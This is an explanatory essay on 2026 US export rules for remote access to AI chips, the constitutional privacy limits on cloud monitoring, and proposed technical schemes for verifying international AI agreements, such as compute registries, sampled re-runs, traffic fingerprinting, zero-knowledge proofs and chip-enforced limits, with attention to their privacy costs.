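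The count also covers "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and workloads as a single system. A cloud company with connected sites in Singapore, Frankfurt and São Paulo may therefore have to add up its customers' use across all three, which gives it a reason to keep one central list of who rents what. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider serving restricted customers on separate machines. This would simplify the count, but operators would still have to identify those customers first.

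The rule also covers access through an intermediary, including a permitted customer that trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it, so identifying the company that signs the contract is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that operators and their suppliers may have to find out who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity. Existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. A start-up that rents chips through a reseller might never learn that the reseller had passed its name to companies further up the supply chain.

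### Where the answers go

Under the 2024 proposal, cloud providers would have reported directly to the government. The 2026 rule leaves most of the information with companies, but data centres have to share it with their chip suppliers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls the customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping. WilmerHale and Katten read the rule more strictly, as presuming in that case that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

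A data centre that wants more chips therefore has good reason to answer its supplier's questions. The supplier may be Nvidia, which already receives operating data from some data centres through Fleet Intelligence, or a server maker that also sells to the customers' competitors. BIS can see the records when it investigates, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) advises companies to prepare for enforcement inquiries.

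The government receives some information routinely. The same rule requires a licence for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents them. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report lists the parties to each transaction, their ultimate parents and any further end users, along with the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

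| | Proposal of 2024 | Rule of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check | American cloud providers | Chip suppliers and data centres, mainly outside the United States |
| Whose computing counts | Foreign customers | Companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries, or owned from there |
| What triggers the duty | For identity checks, being a foreign customer; for reports, a model's size and possible abilities | More than 12 million TPP of access |
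| What BIS receives routinely | A report on each such training run | Licence applications, filings for exempt uses, monthly reports on some chip sales |

The newer rule gives the American government less information overall about individual training runs. But it spreads the checking among chip suppliers and data centres around the world, so many private companies build up ownership files that a thief or a local security service could get at.

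### An exemption that reveals the purpose

Most of the rule depends on quantity and ownership, which an operator can establish without knowing what its customers are computing. One exemption, however, requires the operator to know this. No licence is necessary if the data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", software that suggests things like products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting things, and software that generates new content doesn't qualify.

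To use the exemption, the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. Suppose a retailer with a Chinese parent rents 2,000 H100s in Singapore to choose which products to show its shoppers. That is nearly 32 million TPP, far above the limit. If its supplier claims the exemption, American officials learn that a particular data centre is devoting that much capacity solely to the retailer's recommendations, a purpose they could not have learned from the quantity of computation alone. The retailer could refuse, but then the supplier would need a licence, and officials reviewing the application case by case would probably want to know the purpose anyway.

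The word "exclusively" makes the claim hard to check, because a retailer that trains a chatbot on the same chips for even one weekend no longer qualifies. The data centre can trust the retailer or inspect what the machines are doing. Inspection may be impossible if the retailer uses confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the operator during processing. Most operators will probably rely on a promise in the contract. If BIS came to suspect that retailers were lying, it would have an obvious reason to demand technical evidence of what they ran.

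More exemptions would further reduce customers' privacy. If BIS also exempted medical research or weather forecasting, more customers could avoid needing a licence, but each would first have to disclose what it was working on. A limit based only on the quantity of computing is harsher on harmless users but requires them to disclose less.

### How BIS stretched a law about goods

American export law traditionally applied to goods, software and technology that crossed a border. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over cloud access. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule.

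BIS also maintains that some of this business was already illegal. An October 2023 rule prohibited sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS now says that this phrase covers a Chinese company with remote use of more than half of a data centre's total computing power. It advises companies in breach to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about past business "contestable". If the claims are correct, billing records that a data centre operator kept when it believed the rentals were lawful could become evidence against it.

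The rule is also easy to extend. BIS can lower the 12 million figure or add countries by amending the regulation, and it can notify individual companies in writing that they need a licence for particular items and destinations. These changes require no new equipment, because the data centres will already hold the customer files. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register had already made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition for selling some chips to China, and the November rule extended that requirement to many more places.

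The count covers linked data centres, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without any of them exceeding the limit. Lu notes that Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who favoured identity checks on cloud customers, had already warned in 2023 that a customer could split a big project into small ones. This gap gives officials a motive to extend the checks, and closing it would take a combined database of the operators' customers, as in the earlier example of the fifteen cloud companies.

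### Usage data and content in American law

Lu, a 2025 graduate of Stanford Law School, examined how far the US Constitution would restrict this kind of monitoring. She wrote before the November rule, but her central distinction between usage data and content applies to it. Usage data are the records a provider keeps to run its business, such as who rented how many chips, for how long and how they paid. Content is anything the customer puts on the machines, including training data and the model itself. She argues that the government can obtain usage data fairly freely, but that forcing providers to open encrypted content would probably be unconstitutional.

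The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A search occurs when officials violate a person's actual and reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the numbers a person dials are unprotected because the telephone company records them for its own business. The Court distinguished these numbers from the content of the calls. Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to IP addresses. Lu concludes that logs of computing use probably fall outside the Fourth Amendment too.

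If she is right, the law gives the least protection to the kind of records that a verification system would collect most. A newspaper would have little ground for complaint if its rental bill revealed that it had begun a large investigation. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) leaves some room for doubt, because the Court protected the location records that phone companies hold, even though those records don't include the content of calls. The justices stressed how much the records revealed and how little choice people have about carrying a phone. A customer might therefore have a better claim to protection for a minute-by-minute log of its chip use than for a monthly bill. But people don't need a thousand GPUs to take part in ordinary life, so a court could easily decide that *Carpenter* doesn't apply.

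Lu bases her case for the privacy of content on the steps customers take to protect it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing. She compares these steps to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as creating a reasonable expectation of privacy. One federal court has likened encrypted files to objects in an opaque container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that the comparison fails because encrypting a message is more like writing it in a foreign language, and the law never protected people from a reader who could translate. Other scholars reply that anyone can learn a language, but only people with the key can read an encrypted message. The Supreme Court has not settled the point, though its later decisions on phones suggest that it takes the scale of digital records seriously, which helps Lu's case.

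Customers might also have consented to a search by accepting a cloud company's terms of service. Courts disagree about this. A federal court in California held in 2020 that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive had agreed to scanning. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that an internet provider's right to access its customers' email did not end their privacy in it. The big cloud companies' current terms leave customers in control of their data and don't announce monitoring for the police, so Lu thinks they may not amount to consent. A company could weaken this protection by rewriting its terms. In a case she cites, a New York court found that clear notice of cooperation with law enforcement was enough to establish consent.

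### When a provider becomes the government's agent

A private company can search its customers' files without violating the Fourth Amendment, which binds only the government. If the company searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search. Some appeals courts look at whether officials knew of the search and whether the company meant to assist them, while others look at whether the law compelled the search.

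The nearest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files, because no statute required it to scan. Lu argues that the 2024 proposal likewise would not have made cloud providers government agents, because it required them to report training runs they knew about but not to search for them.

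Elsewhere in the article she objects that the same proposal might have led providers to examine models and training data, since they would have had to judge what a model could do. The two views are compatible only if providers could lawfully remain ignorant, in which case BIS would have received few reports. A rule that effectively required providers to look would be more useful to the government but easier to challenge. The 2026 rule does include a duty to investigate, but mostly into ownership. Customers disclose that information themselves, and courts would probably treat it like other business records.

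Cloud companies could argue that they have their own business reasons to inspect what customers run, because their terms of use already prohibit harmful activities. Lu takes this argument seriously, and courts have accepted fairly thin statements of business interest from Facebook and Microsoft. But she replies that there is no public sign that the leading providers examine the models their customers train. If they started only after a new law required it, a court would struggle to believe that their reason was commercial.

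Officials who rely on a private search are not allowed to look further than the company did. If a program flags a training run and no employee checks it, some appeals courts would require a warrant before officials open the customer's files, although others have been more permissive. A provider that wants its reports to hold up in court therefore has a reason to have its staff look through the customer's work first, which could reduce privacy.

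### Whether Congress could order a decryption tool

The First Amendment protects people and companies from compelled speech as well as from censorship. Compulsory business disclosures are usually lawful if they are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Names, payment details and hours of use should easily meet that standard. Judging whether a model could help criminals involves opinion, so Lu expects courts to examine a requirement to do so more strictly. A statement that a customer uses its chips "exclusively" for recommendations falls between these cases, because it is factual but the company making it may be unable to tell whether it is true.

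Her most ambitious argument is that forcing a provider to unlock customers' encrypted content would be compelled speech. A provider that doesn't have the customer's key can't hand over readable data, so the government would have to make it build a way in. Courts have accepted since the 1990s that computer code can be a form of speech. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have publicly promised their customers confidentiality, and in her view their encryption software expresses that commitment, so an order to write code that defeats it would force them to convey the opposite message. The government would then have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. She thinks a general backdoor would fail this test, because it would expose every customer to find a few dangerous models, and criminals could get around it by adding their own encryption.

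Other scholars object that much code is simply functional. A decryption tool, they argue, opens a file as a key opens a door, and conveys no message. Lu replies that code can both perform a function and convey a message. No court has ruled on the question in a case like this one. The courts came closest in 2016, when Apple challenged on these grounds a judge's order to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before they could decide. Lu's Fourth Amendment argument has more case law behind it, but it is less absolute, since officials with a warrant may search even the most private places.

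She recommends that governments either collect only objective usage figures or adopt technology that confirms compliance without exposing anything else. She admits that with the first, simpler option, regulators would detect less because they would receive less information.

### Customers outside the United States

Lu's analysis concerns what the American government may demand from American providers and their customers, so it may give little help to those the 2026 rule affects most. A Chinese company renting chips in Johor, or a Thai hospital whose ownership papers end up in a supplier's files, may have no rights under the US Constitution, since its limits on searches may not protect foreigners abroad. The companies that collect the information are often foreign too, and they agreed to collect it as a condition of getting the chips.

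An international agreement would widen this gap. American and Chinese inspectors would each want to know about the other country's developers, and each government might have weaker duties to the other's citizens than to its own. Any limit on what the data centre and its suppliers may pass on would have to be in the agreement itself, unless the laws of the customer's home country apply to them.

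## Checking a data centre's work without reading it

Knowing who rents a data centre's chips does not establish what the chips are doing, as the exemption for recommender systems showed. An AI agreement would raise the same problem with more at stake, because the party making the promise might be a government. Foreign inspectors could find out by reading everything the chips process, but they would also see company secrets, military work and chatbot users' private messages. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to check an operator's account of its work while reading very little of the data.

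### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a scheme in which owners of large clusters declare them to an inspector, along with the jobs that ran on them. The inspector must then confirm that the declared jobs ran as described, that they obeyed the rules, that the chips ran no other large jobs, and that no large cluster is missing from the list. The scheme is only as good as its weakest check, because that is the one a cheat will exploit.

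To show that its chips did nothing else, an operator has to account for their time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry of chip activity, which the operator uses to show that too few hours remain for a violation. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its registry lists jobs that add up to 6.9 million. At 30 percent utilisation, the missing 300,000 hours could supply

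300,000 × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.3 ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

That is about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and roughly a three-hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The gap doesn't matter if an agreement forbids only runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but if it forbids runs the size of GPT-3's, inspectors would need a fuller account of what everyone did.

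The registry also has to include permitted work, even work unrelated to AI. A weather service that uses the same chips as an AI laboratory must either show what it ran or move to other machines. The RAND paper limits its proposals to activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, partly because checking smaller users would intrude on less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware.

### Re-running a random sample

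A registry is useful only if its entries are true. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early five-step scheme for testing them. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google's DeepMind laboratory trained in 2022.)

1. During training, software built into each chip pauses it at random moments and computes a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The chip keeps this short fingerprint, and the operator keeps the data behind it.
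2. The operator stores a transcript of the training run, consisting of the training data, the settings and copies of the model from successive stages.
3. The inspector picks chips at random and reads their fingerprints. For each one, the operator has to name the transcript that explains it. At this point the operator hands over only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one version of events.
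4. The operator brings the transcript itself to a small computing facility that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The facility takes a saved copy of the model, repeats the next stretch of training and compares the result with the next saved copy.
5. The facility checks the transcript against the agreement, for example by adding up the computation or testing the finished model, and reports whether it passed.

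The inspector never sees the training data or the model. The comparison in step 4 has to allow for small differences because tiny hardware variations add up, so even an honestly reported run will not repeat exactly.

Re-running everything would take as much computing as the original work, but a small random sample is enough to catch a large violation. Suppose that 1 percent of all work segments break the rule. One random check misses the violation with probability 0.99, and 300 checks all miss it with probability

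0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05.

The inspector therefore has a 95 percent chance of catching the operator, whether there are a hundred thousand segments or ten billion. If there are a million, the inspector has read 0.03 percent of them.

Sampling is much worse at finding something rare. If only one segment in a million breaks the rule, an inspector who checks 300 will find it about once in 3,300 attempts. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the inspector would have to read 950,000 segments. How intrusive sampling is therefore depends heavily on the rule being enforced. Sampling suits a limit on giant training runs, because such a run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but enforcing a ban on asking a chatbot one particular question would require inspectors to read nearly everything.

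Shavit did a similar calculation for inspecting chips. A run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes 115,000 days of work by one H100 at full speed, so finishing within 30 days requires about 3,800 chips. In a fleet of 100,000, that is 3.8 percent. If each chip saves a fingerprint once every ten days on average, a chip that took part for the full 30 days has at least one with 95 percent probability. A random inspection then finds evidence with probability

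0.038 × 0.95 ≈ 0.036,

and 63 inspections all fail with probability 0.964<sup>63</sup>, or about 10 percent. Repeating this every 30 days comes to roughly 770 inspections a year. Only fingerprints from after the run has passed the limit count as evidence, so strictly the guarantee covers runs at least twice as large as the limit.

Smaller runs need many more inspections, as Shavit's figures for a 90 percent chance of detection show.

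| Run to detect | Size in FLOP | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM, a Google model of 2022 | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 771 | 77,200 |
| Hypothetical much larger model | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 60 | 6,020 |

The last column treats all the world's chips as one fleet, which is Shavit's answer to companies that each lend a few chips to the same forbidden run. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That fleet equals 30 million H100s, still more than the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts as sold by the end of 2025, though sales are rising fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which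 inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Shavit left personal computers out of the scheme, because policing what citizens run on them would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". But the scheme still affects small users of data-centre chips, because the operator has to keep a transcript of every training run, however small, on the chips that inspectors sample. Without a transcript, an inspector can't tell a small run from a piece of a big one. Shavit wanted to exempt some chips for teaching and small-scale research, but found no reliable way to confirm that their owners were not linking them together.

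The scheme's main technical weakness is that an operator might invent a transcript. Researchers had already fooled early versions of the re-running test when Shavit wrote, and the paper left a reliable version as an open problem. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* listed more than a dozen extra tests, such as confirming that the model's starting values and the order of its training data were random, but it remained unclear which would be enough.

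### What leaves the checking facility

The inspector fears that the operator will rig the computers used for re-running to pass every test, while the operator fears that the inspector will copy its model. Under the RAND paper's proposal, the inspector's side would supply and run those computers, and the operator's side would guard the room, block radio signals and make sure nobody carried data out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" and estimates that most verification technology will need years of development. It describes the prospects for agreements overall as better, because states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access.

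If the facility reports only pass or fail, 300 checks release at most 300 bits of information, about as much as 38 letters of text. That is too little to smuggle out a model, but a yes-or-no question can be about anything. One bit is enough to reveal whether a run exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or whether a set of messages mentions the opposition leader.

An operator could exclude the second question by reading every test program before it runs. But an operator who knows the tests can prepare for them, so inspectors have a reason to keep some secret. Shavit counts secret tests as an advantage for the inspector, because the operator has to commit to a transcript without knowing what the inspector will look for. The RAND paper suggests a compromise in which a program approved by both sides restricts what the secret tests can do. For example, it might let them run a model but not copy its internal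 values. That would protect the developer's property, but a test could still search users' messages for a name unless the approved program also ruled that out.

### Fingerprinting all the traffic

Shavit's scheme depends on software inside the operator's own chips, and a state with unlimited access to the chips could probably tamper with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the recording to the cables that connect a data centre with the outside world. This is meant to stop an operator from doing undeclared work and secretly sending out the results. The paper concentrates on data centres that run language models for customers.

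1. Inspectors monitor the building to make sure that every cable out of it passes through a recording device.
2. A customer's message arrives in encrypted form. The data centre's gateway decrypts it, and the device intercepts it just afterwards, while it is readable. The model's reply passes through the device on its way out.
3. The device removes places where the operator could hide a signal. It replaces arbitrary numbers in the packets' address labels and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule. The two sides generate the replacement numbers together, with a digital coin flip that neither can control.
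4. The device computes a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of the same light, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is going out.
5. The operator stores the full text of the traffic.
6. Later, the inspector challenges a particular hash. The operator looks up the messages behind it and sends them to a privacy-preserving checking facility.
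7. The facility runs the same inputs through the same model. If the output produces the same hash, the data centre must have done the work that the operator declared.

The inspector can repeat the last two steps as often as the agreement allows. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1 percent of its records, however much traffic there is.

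The splitter removes the need for a processor that both sides trust. The inspector can supply the device that computes the hashes, and the operator can watch everything it sends. Both sides rely instead on the behaviour of light in glass, which is much easier to check than the circuits of a modern chip.

Nobody has built the whole device yet. A software simulation of one part handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. But most of the components are already in commercial use. The German stock exchange, for instance, has dozens of devices that record and time-stamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

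They also acknowledge weaknesses. Language models can give slightly different answers to the same input, and an operator could hide information in those differences. Making the models perfectly repeatable would prevent most of this, and some developers have nearly achieved that repeatability. The device can't detect secret work that stays inside the building, or signals that leave by another route. Inspectors could add taps between the servers or even between individual chips, but these would record the calculations themselves. The RAND paper estimates that one such tap would fill a one-terabyte hard drive in ten seconds or less, so it too could record only a sample of the traffic.

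### An archive of private conversations

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs answering customers around the clock would store at most 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year. At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of what such a data centre costs, so cost would not prevent the operator from keeping everything. They think more efficient storage could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

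Much of this archive would be private conversations, such as someone asking about a rash, a lawyer drafting a contract, or an employee wondering whether to report her boss. The inspector would check almost none of it. If each hash covered 100 packets, the estimate implies about 63 trillion hashes a year, and 3,200 challenges would check one in 20 billion of them. But the operator can't know which hashes the inspector will pick, so it has to keep the text behind all of them.

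A company that would otherwise delete conversations after a month would have to keep them for as long as the agreement required. A court, police force or intelligence service might then be able to demand them under national law without involving the inspector. The hashes would make the records better evidence by showing that the company had not altered them. An agreement could forbid such uses, but each government would have to make its own agencies comply.

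Cankaya and colleagues calculate detection rates for random samples, but their design lets the inspector decide which hashes to challenge. Both sides know when each hash arrived, so an inspector who learned from another source when a dissident was online could challenge the hashes from those minutes. The two sides could prevent this by picking the hashes with the same kind of joint coin flip that the device uses on packet labels, but then an inspector with a good tip could not follow it up. According to the RAND paper, inspectors who find ambiguous evidence would start focused investigations and demand more intrusive checks, so there would probably be pressure to allow exceptions to random selection.

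A hash conceals a text only if the text is hard to guess. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has about 200,000 of them. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the inspector could compute all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and read every reply by looking them up. Longer texts are safer. Cankaya and colleagues assume a specialised chip that tries 5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> possibilities in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one, then

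1,000<sup>7</sup> = 10<sup>21</sup>,

so about seven tokens would hold out for a month against one chip. They recommend at least ten, or hashing 100 packets together, which makes guessing hopeless.

Customers who encrypt their work would be harder to accommodate. If traffic stays encrypted inside the data centre, Cankaya and colleagues propose that the operator store the keys alongside the records. For taps between chips, the RAND paper suggests either a limited disclosure of keys or doing without confidential computing in normal operation. A hospital that relies on confidential computing might have to accept weaker protection so that a foreign government could check its cloud provider's work.

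The equipment would already fingerprint all the traffic, so a broader search would require no changes to it. The parties would only have to add a test at the checking facility or change the rules for choosing hashes. The operator would know, because it has to supply the messages, but the people who wrote them would probably never find out.

### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to send messages or models to a checking facility. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described how to do something similar with nuclear warheads. Suppose a country offers a warhead for dismantling. An inspector wants to know that it is real, but the country won't reveal the warhead's design. The inspector has access to one reference warhead that both sides accept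 as genuine.

A beam of neutrons hits the object, and detectors behind it count the ones that get through. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the country secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a detector should count 200 neutrons behind a real warhead, the country might load it with 800, and one that should count 350 gets 650. After a test on a real warhead, every detector reads about 1,000, and the inspector learns only that the object matches. A fake with a different shape or material produces uneven counts.

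The country could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. So it has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test. If the set made for the fake ends up behind the real warhead, its readings will be uneven. A cheating country has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, but only about a 0.1% chance over ten rounds.

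For AI, the proof is mathematical. A company first publishes a commitment to its model, much like a hash. It can then prove that this model produced a certain output from a certain input, without revealing the model. In principle it can hide the input and output too and prove only that they satisfy the agreement.

The difficulty is how much computing a proof requires. Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic methods were too inefficient for the largest training runs. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, reported proving a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, whereas the run itself takes only seconds. Training is harder to prove. The method in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10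 million parameters. GPT-3 has 17,500 times as many parameters, and its training took many thousands of steps.

Sampling would make proving a model's answers more manageable. If an operator had to prove only the 3,200 outputs an inspector picked, at 15 minutes each, the work would take 800 hours on one machine, or about eight hours on a hundred. Larger models would take longer, though faster methods may offset some of the extra time. The operator would still have to keep the archive, because it could not prove anything about a message it had deleted. A proof also covers only the work the operator submits, so inspectors would still have to account for the remaining chip-hours.

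### Inferring the work from power use

Power meters and temperature sensors are simpler than proofs and don't read any data. A chip's electricity use rises and falls with its workload, and training a model tends to leave a different pattern from answering customers. According to the RAND paper, such readings may be able to distinguish the two but are too coarse to show which kind of model someone is training.

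The number of operations is hard to calculate from power use. The share of a chip's capacity that a job uses can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent. The energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the movement of data and the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. An inspector may therefore have several possible explanations for the same hour of readings.

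An operator that wants to deceive the inspector can make its work harder to classify, because it controls what the chips do and can make one kind of work look more like another. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, classification from power use and similar readings is likely to be difficult when the cheat is a well-resourced state. It would be more feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code and learn what readings known jobs produce, so inspectors who start by measuring power use could end up asking to read the code as well.

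These readings may reveal more about a start-up or a university laboratory than about a government that is breaking the agreement, because an ordinary customer has no reason to disguise its work. The readings that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects might be too weak to verify compliance with a treaty but still good enough for a supplier to work out when a customer began training a model.

The same paper is more optimistic about restricting what chips can do. Operators could divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Text answers are small enough to pass through a slow connection, but large-scale training requires the groups to exchange far more data. An inspector would check the cables and the equipment that limits their speed, without needing to see any code or messages. The restriction would also stop lawful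 training on those machines, so it suits data centres that only run trained models for customers. Restrictions built into the chips raise other questions about who controls the machine.

### Watching buildings and people

Sampling cannot find a cluster that is missing from the inspector's list, and hash commitments are useless if the operator has run an extra cable through the wall. Inspectors would need other evidence to detect either, and gathering it means observing much more than computation.

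| Method | What it adds | What else it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in data centres | Evidence that nobody moved or tampered with chips and sensors | Technicians' movements and working hours |
| Visits during construction | A search for hidden rooms | The layout and security of the site |
| Satellite and infrared images | Signs of undeclared data centres | Every other building in the area |
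| Suppliers' records and financial audits | Purchases that don't match the declarations | Business with unrelated customers |
| News reports and social media | Hints of secret construction | The lives of workers and neighbours |

The RAND paper treats all of these as supplements, because a determined state could get around each one. Still, hiding a data centre would involve more contractors and employees, any of whom might reveal it.

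Some design choices limit how much cameras intrude. The IAEA uses cameras that show signs of tampering, and its inspectors can examine the recordings at the site. A data centre could do the same, so that no live video left the building. Most data centres already have security cameras, so this would be a fairly small change for their staff. However, the monitoring could easily be extended to people, because a camera pointed at a rack of chips also records who opens it.

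The paper puts more weight on what employees could report. It counts 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a large secret project might involve hundreds of potential witnesses. An operator could send relevant employees to regular private meetings in a building that the inspector controls. If every meeting lasted the same amount of time, the employer could not tell who had reported something. The two sides would agree on the permitted questions beforehand, and employees could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets. More reliable lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but the paper advises against developing them because they could be abused.

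National intelligence agencies would also look for violations, using informants, hacking and intercepted communications. They don't need the other side's consent, and they can search for undeclared sites. Their spying is also the hardest part of verification to confine to AI, because an intercepted phone call may be about anything and the agency decides what to keep. An engineer is also less likely to know that a foreign agency is reading her email than to know about an interview or a camera above the server rack.

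## Rules enforced by the chip itself

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run can report it, but somebody still has to make the operator stop. A terrorist group may not care about sanctions, and a powerful state may be able to withstand them. Some engineers therefore want chips that would block the forbidden computation themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed proposal of this kind, called flexHEG. The paper is the first volume of a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research agency, and develops an idea of David Dalrymple, a co-author.

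### What goes inside the enclosure

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a smaller chip, the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favours putting the guarantee processor on the only route by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The processor could then read everything that passes, compare it with a rule, and encrypt whatever leaves. It would also hold a secret key for signing statements about the AI chip's work.

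The enclosure protects both chips from the owner, who has physical possession of them and may have a strong motive to cheat. If the owner only has to prove what the chip did, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because an inspector can see the damage afterwards. Enforcing a rule takes more, because an owner who no longer minds being caught could cut out the guarantee processor and keep using the AI chip. The enclosure would therefore need sensors, such as a fine wire mesh in its walls, to detect a break-in. It could then erase the secret keys, or ruin the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

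### One training run, from power-up to certificate

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a company trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At 30 percent utilisation the run takes

20,000 × (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.3 × (5.2 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

or about a third of the limit. Petrie and Aarne describe how the chips could prove that the run stayed below it.

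1. The operator turns every chip off and on again, which clears its memory. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new session number and starts counting from zero.
2. During training, it counts the operations its own chip performs, using the chip's performance counters or the instructions the chip receives.
3. Whenever the chip sends results to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log. The log lists every chip whose work could have contributed to those results, with a count for each.
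4. The guarantee processor at the other end merges this log with its own. Where both have a figure for the same chip, it keeps the higher one.
5. It also logs a hash of any data that comes from outside the cluster.
6. When the model is finished, a guarantee processor adds up the counts and signs a certificate stating that the model took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The separate counts prevent the system from counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. The log needs little storage, about 560 kilobytes for 20,000 chips at 28 bytes each.

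The fifth step guards against a company disguising a half-trained model as training data and loading it into a "new" run. An auditor could check for this by inspecting samples of the data, but the company would have to reveal them. The alternative is to admit only data whose hash someone recorded months earlier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, with a three-month wait, a company would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by chaining together runs of 10<sup>26</sup>.

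A foreign inspector who reads the certificate learns that the model is under the limit, but not how far under, how many chips the company used, or what data it had. The company keeps the detailed log, which includes the number of chips, in case it later combines this model with another.

### A chip that reports and a chip that forbids

A flexHEG device can be limited to producing certificates. The chip then runs whatever the owner likes, and the owner decides whether to hand the certificates over. The device can also enforce the cap. The guarantee processor then blocks the operation that would take the run past 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the violation can't happen and nobody needs a certificate.

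Dalrymple originally had in mind chips that would enforce an agreed set of rules themselves and send nothing back, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The definition in Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (2025) requires that owners can trust the device not to help anyone violate their confidentiality. Under such a scheme, the newspaper with the leaked government files could sort them on its own chips without leaving any record with a ministry.

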